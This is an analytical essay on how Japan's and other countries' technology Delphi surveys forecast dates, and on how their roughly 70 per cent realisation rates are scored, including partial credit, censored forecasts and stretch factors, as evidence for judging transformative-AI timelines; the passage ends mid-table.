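# What the scored record of national technology Delphi surveys implies for predicting transformative AI

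## National technology surveys and the question of transformative AI

A national technology Delphi is a government-sponsored survey about future technologies. Its organisers send hundreds of statements, such as "an HIV vaccine is developed", to a large panel of experts and ask in what year each will come true. They then show the experts how the group answered and ask again. Japan has run such a survey about every five years since 1971, and Germany, South Korea, Austria, Britain and other countries have run their own. The surveys look about thirty years ahead, so many of the predicted dates have passed. Japanese panels have reviewed the first five surveys and judged that about 70 per cent of the statements came true, fully or partly.

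National technology Delphi surveys are among the largest and oldest collections of long-range expert forecasts. They therefore interest people who must decide how far to trust a different sort of expert forecast, about when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Much of the evidence about its timing is expert opinion, which nobody can fully score until it arrives or the forecast dates pass.

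### How a Delphi survey arrives at a date

The fifth Japanese survey, which came out in 1992, asked experts to date 1,149 topics, each a statement about a future technology, such as an HIV vaccine. To choose the topics, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) convened a committee of 30 experts, who divided science and technology into 16 areas. Thirteen subcommittees of five to ten experts each then wrote the topics (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994, *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*). The Delphi method doesn't specify how to write the questions, and this step often takes longer than any other part of a survey. A panel can only date developments that a committee thought to include.

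Each topic belongs to one of four development stages: a phenomenon explained, a technology developed, a technology put to practical use, or a technology widely used. "Developed" means something like a first prototype. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) gives the vaccine topic as "Development of an HIV vaccine", so the experts were predicting when a vaccine would be developed, which could be well before most clinics had it. The stages can be far apart. Yokoo reports that experts in Japan's ninth survey expected a drug against the spread of cancer by 2023 and its general clinical use only by 2032.

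For the first round, NISTEP sent questionnaires to 3,334 people in industry, universities and government, and 2,781 replied, including 164 in medical care and health. For each topic they gave a year, the topic's importance, the obstacles to it and their own degree of expertise. Respondents in these surveys need not name a year. In the eleventh survey, MEXT, the Japanese science ministry, offered options from "already realised" through five-year bands to "2051 or later", as well as "will not be realised" and "don't know".

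The organisers then sort the years from earliest to latest and mark the median, which is the halfway point, and the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In the second round the experts get the same questions with this summary, and may keep or change their first answers. In the fifth survey 2,385 people answered both rounds, 139 of them in medical care and health. If all 139 gave a year for the vaccine, the median was the 70th answer in order, and the middle half ran from about the 35th to the 105th.

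NISTEP takes the second-round median as the forecast date. For the HIV vaccine it was 2003, eleven years after publication. Expert panels judged the topic unrealised in late 2009 and gave technical difficulty as the reason.

A median of 2003 means that about half of those who named a year named 2003 or later, so the panel as a whole was not sure of a vaccine by then. The middle half measures how far the experts differ from one another, not how unsure each of them is. If every member of a panel privately thought "some time between 1998 and 2030" and wrote down 2003, the middle half would have no width.

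A forecast date can also obscure how many experts think the technology will never be built. *Japanese and German Technology Forecast Survey (Mini-Delphi)*, by Satoh, Taguchi and Kuwabara, describes a joint survey from the mid-1990s. Both countries' panels forecast microprocessors made from living cells for 2019, but 25 per cent of the Japanese experts and 14 per cent of the Germans thought nobody would ever build them.

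Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the two rounds of Japan's 2015 survey. In the second round, the median moved in about a fifth of the topics, typically to a date two or three years later, and the spread of answers shrank in about half. Some experts may have learned from their colleagues' answers, while others may have just given in to the group. Kuwahara and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that people who are unsure of an answer look for something to rely on, most obviously the group's average. In the few studies with a third or fourth round, experts who held out against the group often dropped out, or changed their answers against their own conviction to end the questioning. A narrow spread after two rounds is therefore much stronger evidence that the experts agree than that they are right.

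### From RAND to a government routine

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the United States Air Force. Its staff wanted to draw on the knowledge of a committee without the usual faults of one. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) explains that one forceful member can sway an open meeting, and that a group under pressure to conform stops examining its own opinions. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) lists the three features RAND used to address these faults: the experts answer anonymously, they learn of each other's views only through controlled feedback, and a statistic represents the group's opinion. The first trial, in 1948, was an attempt to pick the winners of horse races, and no record survives of how well it did. The work that followed was a military secret, and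 the method became widely known only in the 1960s, mainly through Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), for which participants named scientific breakthroughs they thought both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years.

RAND's version of Delphi involved more argument than most of its successors. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a sequence of four questionnaires in which anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half had to defend or reconsider it. Governments mostly dropped this requirement when they scaled the method up to thousands of people. Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022), in *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, found that organisers of the large surveys, which average about 2,000 participants, seldom asked for reasons, and that both the numerical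 feedback and the reporting of final answers had weaknesses. They suspect the reason is political, since a ministry may want to show that many experts took part. The forecasts that others have since scored therefore came from mass polls with a little feedback, and they are a poor test of what a small panel might achieve if its members had to argue their case.

Japan adopted the Delphi method early and kept using it. According to Cuhls's *Shaping the Future* (2016), forecasting fell out of favour in most other countries in the 1970s because forecasters had not foreseen the oil shock, while the Japanese concluded that an unpredictable future called for more frequent updates. The figures below for the first five surveys come from Yokoo, and those for the eleventh from NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019).

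| Japanese survey | Published | Topics | Experts answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1971 | 644 | 2,482 |
| Second | 1977 | 656 | 1,316 |
| Third | 1982 | 800 | 1,727 |
| Fourth | 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 |
| Fifth | 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 |
| Eleventh | 2019 | 702 | 5,352 |

In the summer of 2024, NISTEP asked experts about roughly 836 topics for its twelfth survey, looking ahead to 2055 (*第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い*, 2024). More than 4,700 experts contributed, and the final report came out in March 2026 (Koiwai, *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*, 2026).

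Germany copied the fifth Japanese survey almost whole. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research translated the topics, dropped three that did not suit German research, and otherwise made only small changes, such as replacing Tokyo Bay with the Rhine. 857 experts answered in the second round, and the report appeared in 1993. The German team finished before an English account of the Japanese results came out, to keep the two panels independent.

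The translators found that a single word could change how a topic was understood. One Japanese topic concerned capsules that make people grow younger while they sleep. Nobody could tell whether "capsule" meant a pill or a sleeping chamber, so the translators chose the chamber. Another topic described "totally" loss-free use of energy, which some German experts took to mean perpetual motion and marked "never". Satoh and colleagues still report that the two countries' dates differed little overall. This suggests that a second panel would give similar answers, though experts who share a scientific literature can also share its mistakes.

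South Korea held a survey at about the same time. Britain combined a Delphi survey with other methods in its 1994 technology foresight programme, and Austria followed later in the decade.

### What the surveys are for

All of these governments wanted more than predictions. Japan's Science and Technology Agency, which started the series, wanted an overview of where research was heading, for its own planning and for industry. Kuwahara and colleagues cite two British researchers, Martin and Irvine, who concluded that the Japanese officials and managers who used the surveys cared little for exact prediction. These users wanted to notice slow trends in time and to make busy scientists think beyond their daily work every few years.

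Cuhls, who has worked on the German surveys since the early 1990s, goes further and calls it "nonsense" to evaluate the results directly as predictions, because people act on them. In 1972 Japanese ministries, drawing on the Delphi results, signalled to companies that they should bet on the fax machine, so the forecast may have helped bring about its own success. Conversely, if a government withdraws support for a technology because of a survey, the forecast fails and the experts look wrong, even though the survey has done what its organisers hoped. The National Research Council similarly holds that any forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have been without it.

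The accuracy of the forecast dates is still worth checking, although all this is a fair warning against grading a policy instrument by its hit rate. The organisers asked experts for a year, and readers took the answers seriously. In 1990 NISTEP questioned buyers of the fourth survey's report, and 76 per cent of the 247 who replied had used the forecast dates, more than had used any other part of the report. Anyone who plans around such dates needs to know how often they are right.

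Cuhls's objection does show that a miss can have several causes, and that a scorer should ask which one applies. The panels that checked the fifth survey attributed the lack of an HIV vaccine to technical difficulty, which the experts of 1992 had evidently underestimated. They blamed a social problem for the failure to bring a disposal method for high-level nuclear waste into practical use by 2009, so that miss is much weaker evidence of how well the experts had understood the engineering.

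### Transformative AI and the people who date it

Transformative AI is an AI system, or a collection of them, that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whatever its specific abilities. Human-level AI is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. The two might arrive years apart, in either order. Human-level AI might leave daily life much the same for a while if it cost too much to run or governments restricted it. AI that lacked some ordinary human abilities might still remake the economy if it were very good at research and engineering.

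Single capabilities, such as translating speech or playing Go, are even further from what "transformative AI" means. AI can gain any one of them without much effect on how most people live, so an expert who correctly predicts when AI will gain a capability has not predicted when AI will become transformative.

The Delphi stages help to distinguish human-level AI from transformative AI. Human-level AI exists once somebody has developed it. Transformative AI comes some time after wide use, because people must first adopt the technology and then reorganise their work and institutions around it. Since its eighth survey, in 2005, NISTEP has asked for two dates, one for when a technology becomes available and another for when society has it in use. Anyone who names a year for transformative AI has to forecast both dates and a further delay after them. They also have to decide which point in the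 transformation to date. If the change is as gradual as the industrial revolution, which took generations, two experts could foresee the same events and still give dates decades apart.

The twelfth Japanese survey includes topics close to transformative AI, but not the transformation itself. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, 岸本 and 富澤 (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) list among these topics a general-purpose AI above the level of human experts, and measures to deal with a "singularity", the arrival of AI that surpasses humans. The first topic concerns an ability and the second concerns a society's preparations, so a date for either would not establish when the transformation would occur.

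The main reason to ask experts about distant technologies is that other methods are inadequate. Kuwahara and colleagues estimate that patent statistics are useful for looking about five years ahead, and they see hardly any alternative to specialists' estimates for horizons of twenty to thirty years. Extrapolation needs past data and, as the National Research Council points out, depends on whatever drove the trend continuing to drive it. Transformative AI has no such data, since it would happen once. Forecasters extrapolate the computing power used in AI systems, or the systems' test scores, but somebody must still judge how much computing power, or how high a score, would be enough to transform an economy. That judgement is expert opinion of the kind that surveys of AI researchers collect directly.

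How well the scored record of the national surveys applies to these newer forecasts depends largely on where the old errors came from. In both cases, specialists put a year on something that does not yet exist and may be decades off, so the old topics can arguably serve as a reference class, the set of past cases from which one estimates how a new case will go. But a typical old topic was a vaccine, or a solar cell of a stated efficiency, and nothing like an industrial revolution. One should expect the old errors again in forecasts of AI if they came from the way experts think about time, but there is much less reason to if they came from the particular obstacles that vaccines and solar cells ran into.

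## Scoring an old forecast: what the 70 per cent success rate measures

Japan's success rate of about 70 per cent in its old Delphi surveys counts topics as successes even if they came true fifteen years late or only in part. It therefore doesn't measure how often experts named the right year.

### How a panel scores a topic

The panels that scored the first five surveys in 2009 were also preparing the ninth survey. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) describes twelve panels with 135 members in all, from universities, industry and research organisations, who chose the new survey's topics. The panels divided the old topics among themselves, marked each one as fully realised, partly realised or not realised, and recorded why each unrealised topic had failed. *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, adds that the members decided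 each verdict by discussion.

Some topics are easy to score because they include a number that anyone can check. For example, experts in the first survey forecast that somebody would develop solar cell materials with an efficiency above 20 per cent, and the panels marked the topic as realised.

Many topics contain no such number, and these are often scored as partly realised. NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005), which reports an earlier check of the first four surveys, gives three grounds for this score: the topic combines several claims and only some came true, its wording is so loose that the answer depends on how one reads it, or only part of what it calls for exists.

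One topic in the fifth survey, for instance, combined two claims: that scientists would work out how individuals age, and that doctors would use the knowledge in anti-ageing therapy. Another, in the third survey, was "uniform and smooth" traffic flow, with no definition of "smooth". The panels marked both as partly realised, and the published totals don't separate the two kinds of case. The experts made a mistake if half of a two-part topic failed, but if the wording was loose, nobody can tell whether they made one, and the fault lies with the committee that wrote the topic.

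Loose wording also makes the verdicts inconsistent. A version of the traffic topic appeared in each of the five surveys, and Yokoo lists the outcome of each. The first survey forecast a traffic control system for cities of more than a million people, and the panels judged it unrealised. The third survey forecast nearly the same system in wide use in cities of more than half a million, which is harder to achieve, yet the panels judged it partly realised.

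### The assessments of 2009 and 2022

The panels of 2009 reached the figure of around 70 per cent for the five surveys together. According to Yokoo, the share of topics that came true exactly as written grows over time, but roughly 30 per cent of topics stay unrealised however long one waits. Yokoo concludes that these were impossible within a few decades or had lost their point. Some clearly had lost their point. For example, the fifth survey forecast that by 2004 an international ISDN network, a digital service over telephone lines, would cover almost every country, but no such network exists because another technology took its place.

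NISTEP commissioned the next assessment from the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所). The assessment, described in the institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), covered 1,596 topics. The seventh survey, published in 2001, supplied 1,065 of them, and another 384 had appeared only in the sixth, published in 1997. The other 147 were topics from the fifth survey that the 2009 panels had judged unrealised.

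The researchers first looked for press releases and news reports about each technology and gave each topic a provisional verdict. Where this evidence was inconclusive, they sent an online questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of earlier foresight work then decided the open cases and checked the provisional verdicts, in meetings for each field or in individual interviews. They could also answer "unknown", and the form listed the grounds for a partial verdict separately. The success rate was again about 70 per cent, including partial realisations.

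This assessment is more trustworthy than the 2009 one because it uses written evidence, such as press releases, that a sceptic can check. But relying on such evidence biases the assessment towards positive verdicts. One announcement can be enough to show that a technology exists, while no search can prove that it doesn't, and companies sometimes announce things they never deliver.

The 147 leftover topics, by contrast, lower the success rate, because they had already failed once. If none of them had come true by 2022, about 77 per cent of the other topics must have done so to give 70 per cent overall. By this count, the sixth and seventh surveys may have done somewhat better than 70 per cent.

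### Why fewer topics have come fully true

Panels have checked the forecasts in each of the first five surveys about twenty years after the survey took place. 未来工学研究所's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* reports the results.

| Japanese survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
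| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The combined rate was slightly higher for the fifth survey (68 per cent) than for the first (64 per cent). But the share of topics that came fully true fell with each survey, and by the fifth it was a third of its level in the first.

未来工学研究所 points to a change in the topics. Forecasts for the relatively near future made up 24 per cent of the first survey and only 2 per cent of the fifth, so the later survey had far fewer easy topics. The mix of development stages also changed, with topics about explaining a phenomenon or about a technology in wide use growing from 20 to 33 per cent. Wide use depends on society as much as on engineering, and it is hard to say when a technology has reached it, so panels often rate such topics as only partly realised. The institute adds that the few topics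 from the fifth survey that came fully true were ones the experts had rated as important, and that in this sense they were better successes than those of the first survey.

The change in topics explains part of the fall, but probably not all of it. Suppose that 60 per cent of the near-term topics in the first survey came fully true within twenty years. About 18 per cent of the other topics must then have done so too, to give 28 per cent overall. At the same two rates, about 19 per cent of the fifth survey's topics would have been fully realised, but only 10 per cent were. The loss of near-term topics would therefore account for about half of the fall, or more if over 60 per cent of them came true. The growth in topics that are hard to judge may account for much of the rest.

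Stricter judging is another possibility, because different people did the scoring each time. In 1994 a panel judged that 84 per cent of the second survey's topics had come true at least partly. When NISTEP had the same survey checked again in 2004, the figure was 68 per cent. A technology that exists in 1994 normally still exists in 2004, so either the later judges were stricter or the earlier ones had left out many topics that were not yet due. Even for the same survey in the same year, the fourth survey in 2004, NISTEP's counts give a combined rate of 66 per cent and the table above gives 71, so a gap of five points between two surveys is too small to mean much.

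### What a partial verdict is worth

South Korea has scored its first survey in much the same way. In 1994 Korean experts looked twenty years ahead and predicted when each of 1,174 technologies would be realised. *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2015) reports that, of the 1,109 technologies expected by 2010, 470 were fully realised, 331 partly and 308 not at all. A technology could be rated partly realised because it had several components, or because the concept was ambiguous and the answer depended on the evaluator's point of view.

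Choi and Choi, who work at the institute that conducts the Korean surveys, add the full and partial realisations together and call the total, 72.2 per cent, the survey's "accuracy rate". This gives a partial realisation the same credit as a full one, though it could equally well get half credit or none.

If partial realisations get full credit, the Korean score is 470 plus 331, or 801 out of 1,109, which is 72 per cent. With half credit, the 331 partial realisations add 165.5 points, and the score is 57 per cent. With no credit, only the 470 full realisations count, and the score is 42 per cent. The table applies the same three weights to the counts NISTEP published for the first four Japanese surveys, as they stood in 2004.

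| Survey | Topics scored | Partial = 1 | Partial = ½ | Partial = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, first | 616 | 69% | 52% | 34% |
| Japan, second | 641 | 68% | 47% | 27% |
| Japan, third | 748 | 73% | 48% | 24% |
| Japan, fourth | 933 | 66% | 41% | 16% |
| Japan, all four | 2,938 | 69% | 46% | 24% |
| Korea, first | 1,109 | 72% | 57% | 42% |

The success rate for the four Japanese surveys together ranges from 24 to 69 per cent, depending on a scoring choice unrelated to what the experts predicted. The same choice affects the fifth survey even more, giving it a score of 68, 39 or 10 per cent on the 2009 percentages.

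The credit given to partial realisations also affects comparisons. Japan and Korea are three points apart with full credit, but Korea is 18 points ahead with none. That 18-point gap could mean that the Korean experts forecast better, that their topics were easier, or that their judges were readier to call a technology fully realised. Among the Japanese surveys, the third scores best with full credit and the first scores best with none.

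The right weight for a partial realisation depends on the reader's purpose. A hospital that plans to use a new drug needs the finished drug, so it would count a partial realisation as a failure, while a ministry that wants to know which areas of research will produce results may reasonably count it as a success. Half credit has no particular justification, since a loosely worded topic is not a forecast that was half right. It is safest to quote the shares of fully and partially realised topics separately.

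The rate also depends, though less, on which topics are counted. In its 2005 report, NISTEP counted every topic with a forecast date before 2005, but counted topics with later dates only if they had already come true. In the fourth survey, 202 of the 1,071 topics had forecast dates of 2005 or later. NISTEP kept the 64 that had already come true, three fully and 61 partly, and left out the other 138. This rule gives the published rate of 66 per cent. Leaving out those 64 topics as well would lower the rate to 64 per cent, and counting all 1,071 would lower it to 58 per cent.

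It is reasonable to leave out topics that are not yet due, since nobody has got them wrong, but less reasonable to do so while counting the ones that came early. NISTEP's judges also kept every earlier verdict of "realised" without reviewing it, though they could revise the other verdicts, so any "realised" verdicts that were too generous stayed in the totals.

### A rate without dates or a baseline

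The 2009 assessment did not compare forecast dates with actual dates. Yokoo's explanation, that it is hard to pin down when some topics came true, is fair. The first electronic library, for example, opened long before electronic libraries were in widespread use, and no year in between is an obvious cutoff. But as a result, the realisation rate does not measure how accurate the forecast dates were, even though the survey asked thousands of experts to estimate them.

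If topics are scored without a deadline, their success rate can only rise as time passes. In 1989, 28 per cent of the first survey's topics had come fully true, and by 2004 the figure was 34 per cent. The forecasts had not changed. The score rose because some of the technologies had arrived late.

Cloning illustrates how little the date matters to the score. In the sixth survey, experts expected a technique for cloning livestock from body cells to be in practical use by 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way. The topic would count as "realised" whether practical use followed in 1998 or in 2014, although the experts would have been far too pessimistic in the first case and almost exactly right in the second. Someone who wants to know when transformative AI will arrive needs to know the size of such errors, which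 a realisation rate does not measure, however high it is.

The rate also lacks a baseline, which is the score that somebody with no special knowledge would get. Somebody who knew no science and predicted that all 1,109 Korean technologies would happen would score 72.2 per cent by Choi and Choi's method, the same as the experts. Randomly shuffling the experts' dates among those technologies would not change the rate either. The experts' answers affect it only by determining which technologies were due by 2010.

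The rate mostly reflects how the small committees that wrote the topics chose them. For the eighth survey, NISTEP asked the committees for topics that seemed feasible within the survey's thirty years, with exceptions where necessary. Many topics that competent people consider feasible will probably come true. A high rate may therefore mean that the committees understood their fields, or that they chose unambitious topics. Without some measure of how hard the topics were, we can't tell whether 70 per cent is impressive or poor.

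One useful baseline would be to ask well-informed people outside each field to date the same topics, and see whether the specialists did better. NISTEP found that the topics experts expected early came true more often than those they expected late, so the dates contain some information. Testing the choice of topics would be harder, because one would need a list of the important technologies that no committee thought of. Yokoo acknowledges that the surveys may have missed some.

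### Judges from the same community

Specialists in the same field as the forecasters usually decide whether a forecast came true. This is reasonable, because an outsider can hardly tell whether researchers have explained how nerve cells produce emotion. But specialists may be inclined to see their own field as successful. The 2009 panels were also writing topics for the next survey, so they had some interest in the reputation of the series. They reached their verdicts in open discussion, which risked the group pressure that the Delphi method was meant to avoid.

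Some of the verdicts look generous. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey, including one on artificial intelligence, that came true more than five years early, but the panels had judged all thirteen only partly realised. One was tourist travel around the Earth by spaceship. By 2009 a handful of very rich people had paid for a trip to the International Space Station, so a partial verdict is defensible. Another was that humanity's combined efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget, through natural energy, less waste heat and less heat trapped in the atmosphere. Renewable energy use was growing in 2009, but the planet was still warming, and it is hard to see why the panel did not judge the topic unrealised.

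Other verdicts are strict. One forecast in the fourth survey was that electronic newspapers would be in wide use by 2001. By 2009 millions of people read newspapers on the internet, but the panels judged the forecast unrealised because it specified delivery by satellite or terrestrial broadcasting. They also rejected a forecast of car navigation devices because it specified a fibre-optic gyrocompass and a different technology had taken over. In these examples the panels read a topic more literally when it named a particular component than when it described a broad result.

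Such cases don't establish how large the overall effect is, but a simple calculation shows how much it could matter. In the fifth survey, 58 per cent of the topics were judged partly realised. If a tenth of those verdicts should have been "not realised", the combined rate falls from 68 to 62 per cent, and if a third should have been, it falls to 49 per cent. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers could ask several judges unconnected to the surveys to assess a sample of topics, then measure how often they agree with the panels and with each other.

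### The case for the surveys

The assessors know most of these limits, and they claim less for the surveys than the 70 per cent figure might suggest. Yokoo argues that a perfect score was never possible or even desirable. The committees sometimes included competing technologies, only one of which could succeed. They also deliberately included challenging topics to explore where research might go. Yokoo thinks if nearly 70 per cent of such a list has come true in some form, the results have a certain reliability and the surveys are worth continuing.

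The best support for this view comes from individual topics. In 1971 the first survey described a worldwide system for booking transport and hotel rooms in real time, and direct access to databanks abroad. The fourth, in 1987, included a nationwide exchange for second-hand goods. The fifth, in 1992, included an electronic library for searching and viewing films and television programmes, and a shared virtual space for people who live far apart. None of these topics mentioned the internet, but together they describe much of what people now use it for. A planner who read them at the time would have learned something useful about the direction of communications technology, even though the dates were wrong.

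NISTEP also found that topics the experts had rated as more important generally came true more often. It takes this as a sign that people had made a proper effort to achieve them. If so, the experts had identified goals that researchers and funders were willing to pursue. That is only weak evidence that they could predict, since they may have been naming technologies their own community was about to work on.

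Yokoo and Okuwada (2012), in *Validity of foresight derived from the evaluation of past activities in Japan*, conclude that Delphi surveys are valuable for ideas about the direction of technology in the distant future, and that their effectiveness varies by field. The record supports this kind of claim much better than it supports the phrase "accuracy rate". Yokoo (横尾) also suggests a modest reading of the forecast dates. The first survey gave 2000 as the date for cloning animals from body cells, which in Yokoo's view should be taken to mean only that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run.

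## Comparing forecast dates with actual dates

NISTEP's panels recorded whether each old topic had come true, but not in which year, so the evidence about the accuracy of the dates is indirect. It comes from topics that were still unrealised after their forecast date, topics repeated in several surveys, and smaller studies of particular fields. Most of it indicates that technologies arrive later than experts expect, often by many years. A minority of technologies came early, mainly in the life sciences and medicine.

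### Date errors and stretch factors

The simplest measure of accuracy is the date error, which is the actual year minus the forecast year. If experts forecast a technology for 2000 and it arrives in 2005, the date error is plus five years. A technology that arrives early has a negative date error.

Five years is a small error in a forecast from 1975 but a large one in a forecast from 1995. The stretch factor allows for this by dividing the actual waiting time by the forecast waiting time:

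stretch factor = (actual year − survey year) ÷ (forecast date − survey year)

The 1975 forecast was for a wait of 25 years and the technology took 30, so its stretch factor is 1.2. The 1995 forecast was for five years and the technology took ten, so its factor is 2. A factor below 1 means the technology came early.

The arithmetic mean of stretch factors is misleading. If one technology takes twice as long as forecast and another takes half as long, their factors are 2 and 0.5. The mean is 1.25, which suggests that experts are too optimistic, even though the two errors are proportionally equal and opposite. The geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1 and avoids this problem, as does the median of a large set of factors. Stretch factors are also unstable over short horizons. If experts expected a technology in one year and it took three, its factor is 3, though a two-year delay would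 matter little to most planners.

### Forecasts that have not come true yet

In 1992, Japanese experts expected an HIV vaccine in eleven years. At the end of 2009, 17 years later, there still wasn't one. The stretch factor couldn't be calculated yet, but it had to be more than 17 ÷ 11, or about 1.5. Such a forecast is called censored because the event hasn't happened, so only a lower limit on the delay is known.

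Forecasts for technologies that have not yet arrived have no actual date to compare with the forecast date. Leaving them out makes experts look more accurate than they were, because the technologies that have taken longest are the most likely to be missing.

Suppose someone scores six forecasts. Three of the technologies have arrived, with stretch factors of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.0. The other three haven't, and their factors so far are at least 1.1, 1.5 and 2.5. A scorer who ignores the second group gets a median of 1.2, which makes the experts look only slightly too optimistic.

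The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, uses all six forecasts. One of the six technologies arrived at a factor of 0.8, leaving five sixths still to come. At 1.2 only four forecasts are left to observe, because one technology has already arrived and the record of another stops at 1.1. One of these four arrived at 1.2, so the share still to come falls to 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5 per cent. At 2.0 one of the last two arrived, which halves the share to about 31 per cent. The median is therefore 2.0 rather than 1.2, because 2.0 is where the share first drops below one half.

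The method assumes that the unfinished forecasts will do about as well as the ones with a longer record. This is too optimistic for topics that have become obsolete. According to Yokoo, panels attributed about 30 per cent of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys to the arrival of an alternative technology. In the fifth survey, where 32 per cent of the topics were unrealised, that is about a tenth of all topics. Most of these will never have an actual date, so a scorer should count them separately from delayed topics, especially as a planner who expected one of them may have got something equally useful from the alternative.

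### How many forecasts were late

NISTEP's 2004 check of Japan's fourth survey, published in 1987, allows a rough count of late and early topics. The shares below use the counts in NISTEP's 2005 report but cover all 1,071 topics, including the 138 that NISTEP left out because they were neither due nor realised. 未来工学研究所 gives more favourable percentages for the same year, with 29 per cent of the topics unrealised.

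| Verdict in 2004 | Forecast date before 2005 (869 topics) | Forecast date 2005 or later (202 topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully realised | 17% | 1% |
| Partly realised | 47% | 30% |
| Not realised | 36% | 68% |

The dates were clearly better than random. Topics that experts expected before 2005 were twice as likely to have come true at least partly, and more than ten times as likely to have come true fully.

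By NISTEP's counts, at least 36 per cent of the topics in the table's first column were late, since their dates had passed and nothing had happened. At least 31 per cent of those in the second column were early. The rest of the first column could have been early or late, because a topic with a forecast date of 1995 might have come true in 1990 or in 2003. So if partial realisations count, we can't tell whether the typical forecast in this survey was too early or too late.

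The answer is much clearer if a topic has to come true in full. By that standard, about 720 topics (two thirds of the whole survey) were late and only three were early. The typical stretch factor was therefore above 1, but how far above is unknown because most of the late topics were still unrealised or only partly realised when they were checked.

British experts seem to have done worse. Brandes, in *The UK technology foresight programme* (2009), checked the forecasts of three panels from Britain's 1994 survey. The panels expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had done so by 2006. A statement due by 2004 and still unrealised in 2006 had taken at least twelve years instead of ten or fewer, so its stretch factor was at least 1.2. For a statement due in 2000, the factor was at least 2.

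One reason for the poor British result may be that the panels expected two thirds of their statements to come true within a decade. In the first five Japanese surveys, 未来工学研究所 classed only 18 per cent of the topics as short-term forecasts, roughly those for the next ten years, and about 79 per cent as medium-term. A check after twelve years is a severe test of the British forecasts, since a delay of a few years is enough to make most of them fail. The British technologies may have been no slower to arrive than the Japanese ones.

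### Transport forecasts since 1992

In *Evaluating Delphi survey accuracy in transportation*, Niyazov, Maibakh, Sukharev and colleagues (2026) at HSE University in Moscow checked whether 167 topics from the Japanese surveys of 1992, 1997 and 2001 had come true. The study covers only transport, with topics ranging from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles. It has 647 observations, nearly four per topic, partly because the researchers scored the first and second survey rounds separately.

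HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* reports that only about 25 per cent of the forecasts were accurate, with aviation and rail forecasts the least accurate. This is far below the 70 per cent that NISTEP reports for all fields, but the two figures probably don't measure the same thing. The rounds of a Delphi survey ask about the same topics, so a simple count of the topics that came true should give the same result for each round. The HSE scores were 26.4 per cent for the first round and 23.4 per cent for the second. Unless the two rounds covered different topics, the score must depend partly on the forecast dates, and some of the failures may be technologies that arrived earlier or later than forecast.

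Transport also has one of the lowest realisation rates of any field, along with energy, according to Yokoo. Kulakova, one of the HSE researchers, describes transport as a "system of systems", in which many operators run separate vehicles and infrastructure that must work together. Railways and airports last for decades, and environmental limits and slow institutions delay new technology further. So the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to fields where a new product can be adopted before the old infrastructure wears out.

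The researchers may also have lowered the 25 per cent success rate by counting unrealised forecasts as failures before their dates had passed. The 2001 survey looked about thirty years ahead, and its latest dates were still in the future when the study appeared. The success rate also doesn't measure delay, because the other 75 per cent of forecasts could have missed by two years or by twenty.

The researchers also compared forecasts by the maturity of the technology. Forecasts were least accurate for technologies that were just entering practical use or going through their first improvements, and much more accurate for early research and late adoption. The researchers had expected accuracy to improve as a technology came closer to use. They call the drop in the middle a "forecastability pit" and suggest that many technologies at that stage work but fail for economic reasons.

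Sukharev, another of the researchers, adds that experts may not know which of several similar technologies will win, and gives the example of battery and hydrogen cars. If so, some of the errors are about which technology succeeds rather than when. If only one kind of car could succeed, a panel that forecast dates for both would have got at least one wrong, however well its members understood the pace of engineering.

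The comparison of the two rounds is the weakest result. An overall average of 25 per cent implies that each round supplied about half of the observations, or about 320. The difference of three percentage points therefore amounts to about ten forecasts, and the forecasts are not independent because the same topics recur. Maibakh, who led the work on method, takes the fall as a reason to doubt that repeating the questions improves accuracy, and suggests that experts should meet to discuss their disagreements instead. The figures are consistent with that view, but also with the second round having made no difference.

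The HSE researchers also found that the second round can widen the spread of answers. Yokoo and Koshiba found that in Japan's 2015 survey, the second round narrowed the spread to around five years in about half of the topics. Both results can hold, since the spread may not have narrowed in the other half. But a five-year spread is much smaller than the errors in some of the older forecasts.

### Dates that keep receding

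Four Japanese surveys in a row asked when there would be a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body (metastasis). There was still no such method by the end of 2009. The table shows how the forecast date changed.

| Survey | Forecast date | Years ahead | Years waited by 2009 | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 | 32 | at least 2.0 |
| 1982 | 1999 | 17 | 27 | at least 1.6 |
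| 1987 | 2002 | 15 | 22 | at least 1.5 |
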